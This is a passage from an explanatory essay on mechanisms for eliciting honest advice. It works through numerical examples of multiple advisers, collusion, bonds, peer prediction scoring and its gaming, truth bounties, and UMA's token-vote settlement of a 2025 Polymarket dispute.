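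The advisers would prefer the less informative investigation from Bayesian persuasion, which earns them 0.24 each and leaves the client with nothing. Atakan and colleagues prove that advisers can always get their full commitment payoff in this way. They also show that, outside special cases, if the advisers would gain from the ability to commit, some equilibrium leaves the client better off than having no advice.

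The method works particularly well in the Crawford–Sobel model. At a bias of 0.05, the client can ask both advisers for the exact state and use the lower report if they differ. If one adviser is honest, the other can't change the decision by exaggerating, and understating the state leads to a decision that is worse for the adviser who understates it. Both therefore have reason to report the exact state, which a lone adviser would like to promise to do but can't.

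The method fails if the advisers collude. If the two version A advisers secretly agree to recommend everything, their reports always match. A client who trusts them loses 0.2 on average, and each adviser earns the full 0.3 on every project. In the Crawford–Sobel model, both could add 0.05 to the truth and get exactly the decision they want.

She might try to break up the agreement by rewarding an adviser who warns her when the other recommends acting. A reward of 0.4, which is more than the commission, would tempt a colluding adviser to warn her about a bad project. It would equally tempt an adviser to warn her falsely about a good one, because in both cases the other adviser recommends acting and the commission and reward are the same. Payments that depend only on the reports cannot make it profitable to betray a dishonest agreement without also making it profitable to betray an honest one.

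She could instead choose two advisers with opposite interests, one who earns 0.3 when she acts and one who earns 0.3 when she stays out. Together they would gain nothing by colluding to change her decision. But when their reports conflict, either decision benefits one of them, so her decision alone can't deter both from lying. A bond of 1 that both forfeit when their reports conflict would deter each from lying if the other is honest. The bond depends on disagreement, which anyone can observe.

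All these arrangements depend on the advisers having the same evidence. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two honest advisers will disagree about 32% of projects. Disagreement no longer proves that anyone lied, and the bond of 1 costs each honest adviser an average of 0.32 per project. Babbling also remains an equilibrium.

### Paying people to agree

Peer prediction methods pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's. They suit evidence that is only partly shared, and they check whether reports agree rather than whether they are true. Suppose two reviewers with no stake in the decision study a version A project. Each reviewer's evidence is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's, and the client pays each 1 if their reports match.

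If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with favourable evidence has a 64% chance of matching the other's report by saying "good" and a 36% chance by saying "bad". With unfavourable evidence, the chances are 71% for "bad" and 29% for "good". A reviewer who wants to match therefore does best to be honest in either case, even though nobody ever learns whether the project was good.

Honest reviewers match 68% of the time, so each earns 0.68 on average. Always saying "bad" without looking at the project is also an equilibrium, in which the reviewers match every time and each earns 1.

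The client can remove this temptation by comparing reports across projects. The client still pays 1 when two reports on the same project match, but deducts 1 when a reviewer's report matches the other reviewer's report on a different project. Reviewers who always say "bad" now earn nothing. Honest reviewers match on different projects only 51% of the time, so each still earns 0.17.

The reviewers can get around this too, by basing their ratings on something easier to see than quality. If half the proposals have a blue cover and both reviewers call exactly those projects "good", their ratings match every time on the same project and half the time on different ones. The payment rule cannot distinguish agreement about covers from agreement about quality, so each reviewer earns 0.5, almost three times as much as by being honest. They can do this without conspiring if each expects the other to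 judge by appearances.

A commission makes honest reporting more expensive. Suppose one of the two advisers earns 0.3 whenever the client acts, and she acts whenever this adviser says "good". If his evidence is unfavourable, lying gains him 0.3 but reduces the chance of a match from 71% to 29%. Under the simple agreement rule, the payment for a match must therefore be at least 0.7 to make honesty worthwhile. The client would pay this adviser about 0.48 per project on average for advice worth 0.2 to her, unless she charged him a fixed fee in advance to recover the difference.

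### Settling claims by vote

Another approach is to let others challenge a claim and have a panel or a vote decide who is right. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert have proposed "truth bounties", in which a publisher would deposit money that anyone could win by showing that a published claim was false. Unlike an ordinary bond, a bounty gives people such as former employees a reason to come forward with evidence that the enforcer would not otherwise see.

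Suppose a successful challenge earns a bounty of 1, making a challenge costs 0.5, and the judges are right 80% of the time. Before costs, challenging a false claim brings an average of 0.8, and challenging a true one brings 0.2. People who know which claims are false will challenge only those. If the judges do no better than tossing a coin, challenging either kind of claim brings an average of 0.5 before costs, and readers learn nothing from the bounty. The bounty tests whether a challenger can persuade the judges, so it is useful only if the judges are more likely to accept a true objection than a false one.

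UMA, a blockchain service that settles factual questions, uses a similar method. Someone posts a bond and asserts an answer. If nobody objects within a set time, UMA accepts the answer. Anyone who objects must also post a bond, and the holders of UMA's tokens then vote. The losing side forfeits its bond. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their staked tokens, and those in the majority gain.

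This rule pays voters for agreeing with each other, as peer prediction does. A voter who believes an assertion is false, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority will call it true, does better by voting "true". Usually the facts are the most obvious thing to agree on. But a voter may also have a financial stake in the answer, and large holders have many votes. Someone who casts a quarter of the votes needs slightly more than a third of the rest to win.

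A dispute in March 2025 raised both concerns. Users of the website Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments had not signed one, but UMA's voters settled the question as "yes". Users accused a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question but gave no refunds. The vote does not prove manipulation, because the word "agree" was open to interpretation. Still, the dispute shows that people can lose money on a reasonable reading of the facts, even when the event is public.

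Voters will usually know less about whether a client received good advice, and may judge it by how plausible it sounds. Suppose the version A adviser posts a bond of 1 and forfeits it if voters judge a recommendation unsound. The adviser will withhold a good but unusual project if there is a 40% chance that voters will call it unsound, because the expected forfeit of 0.4 exceeds the commission. The adviser will recommend a bad project that sounds sensible if that chance is only 10%.
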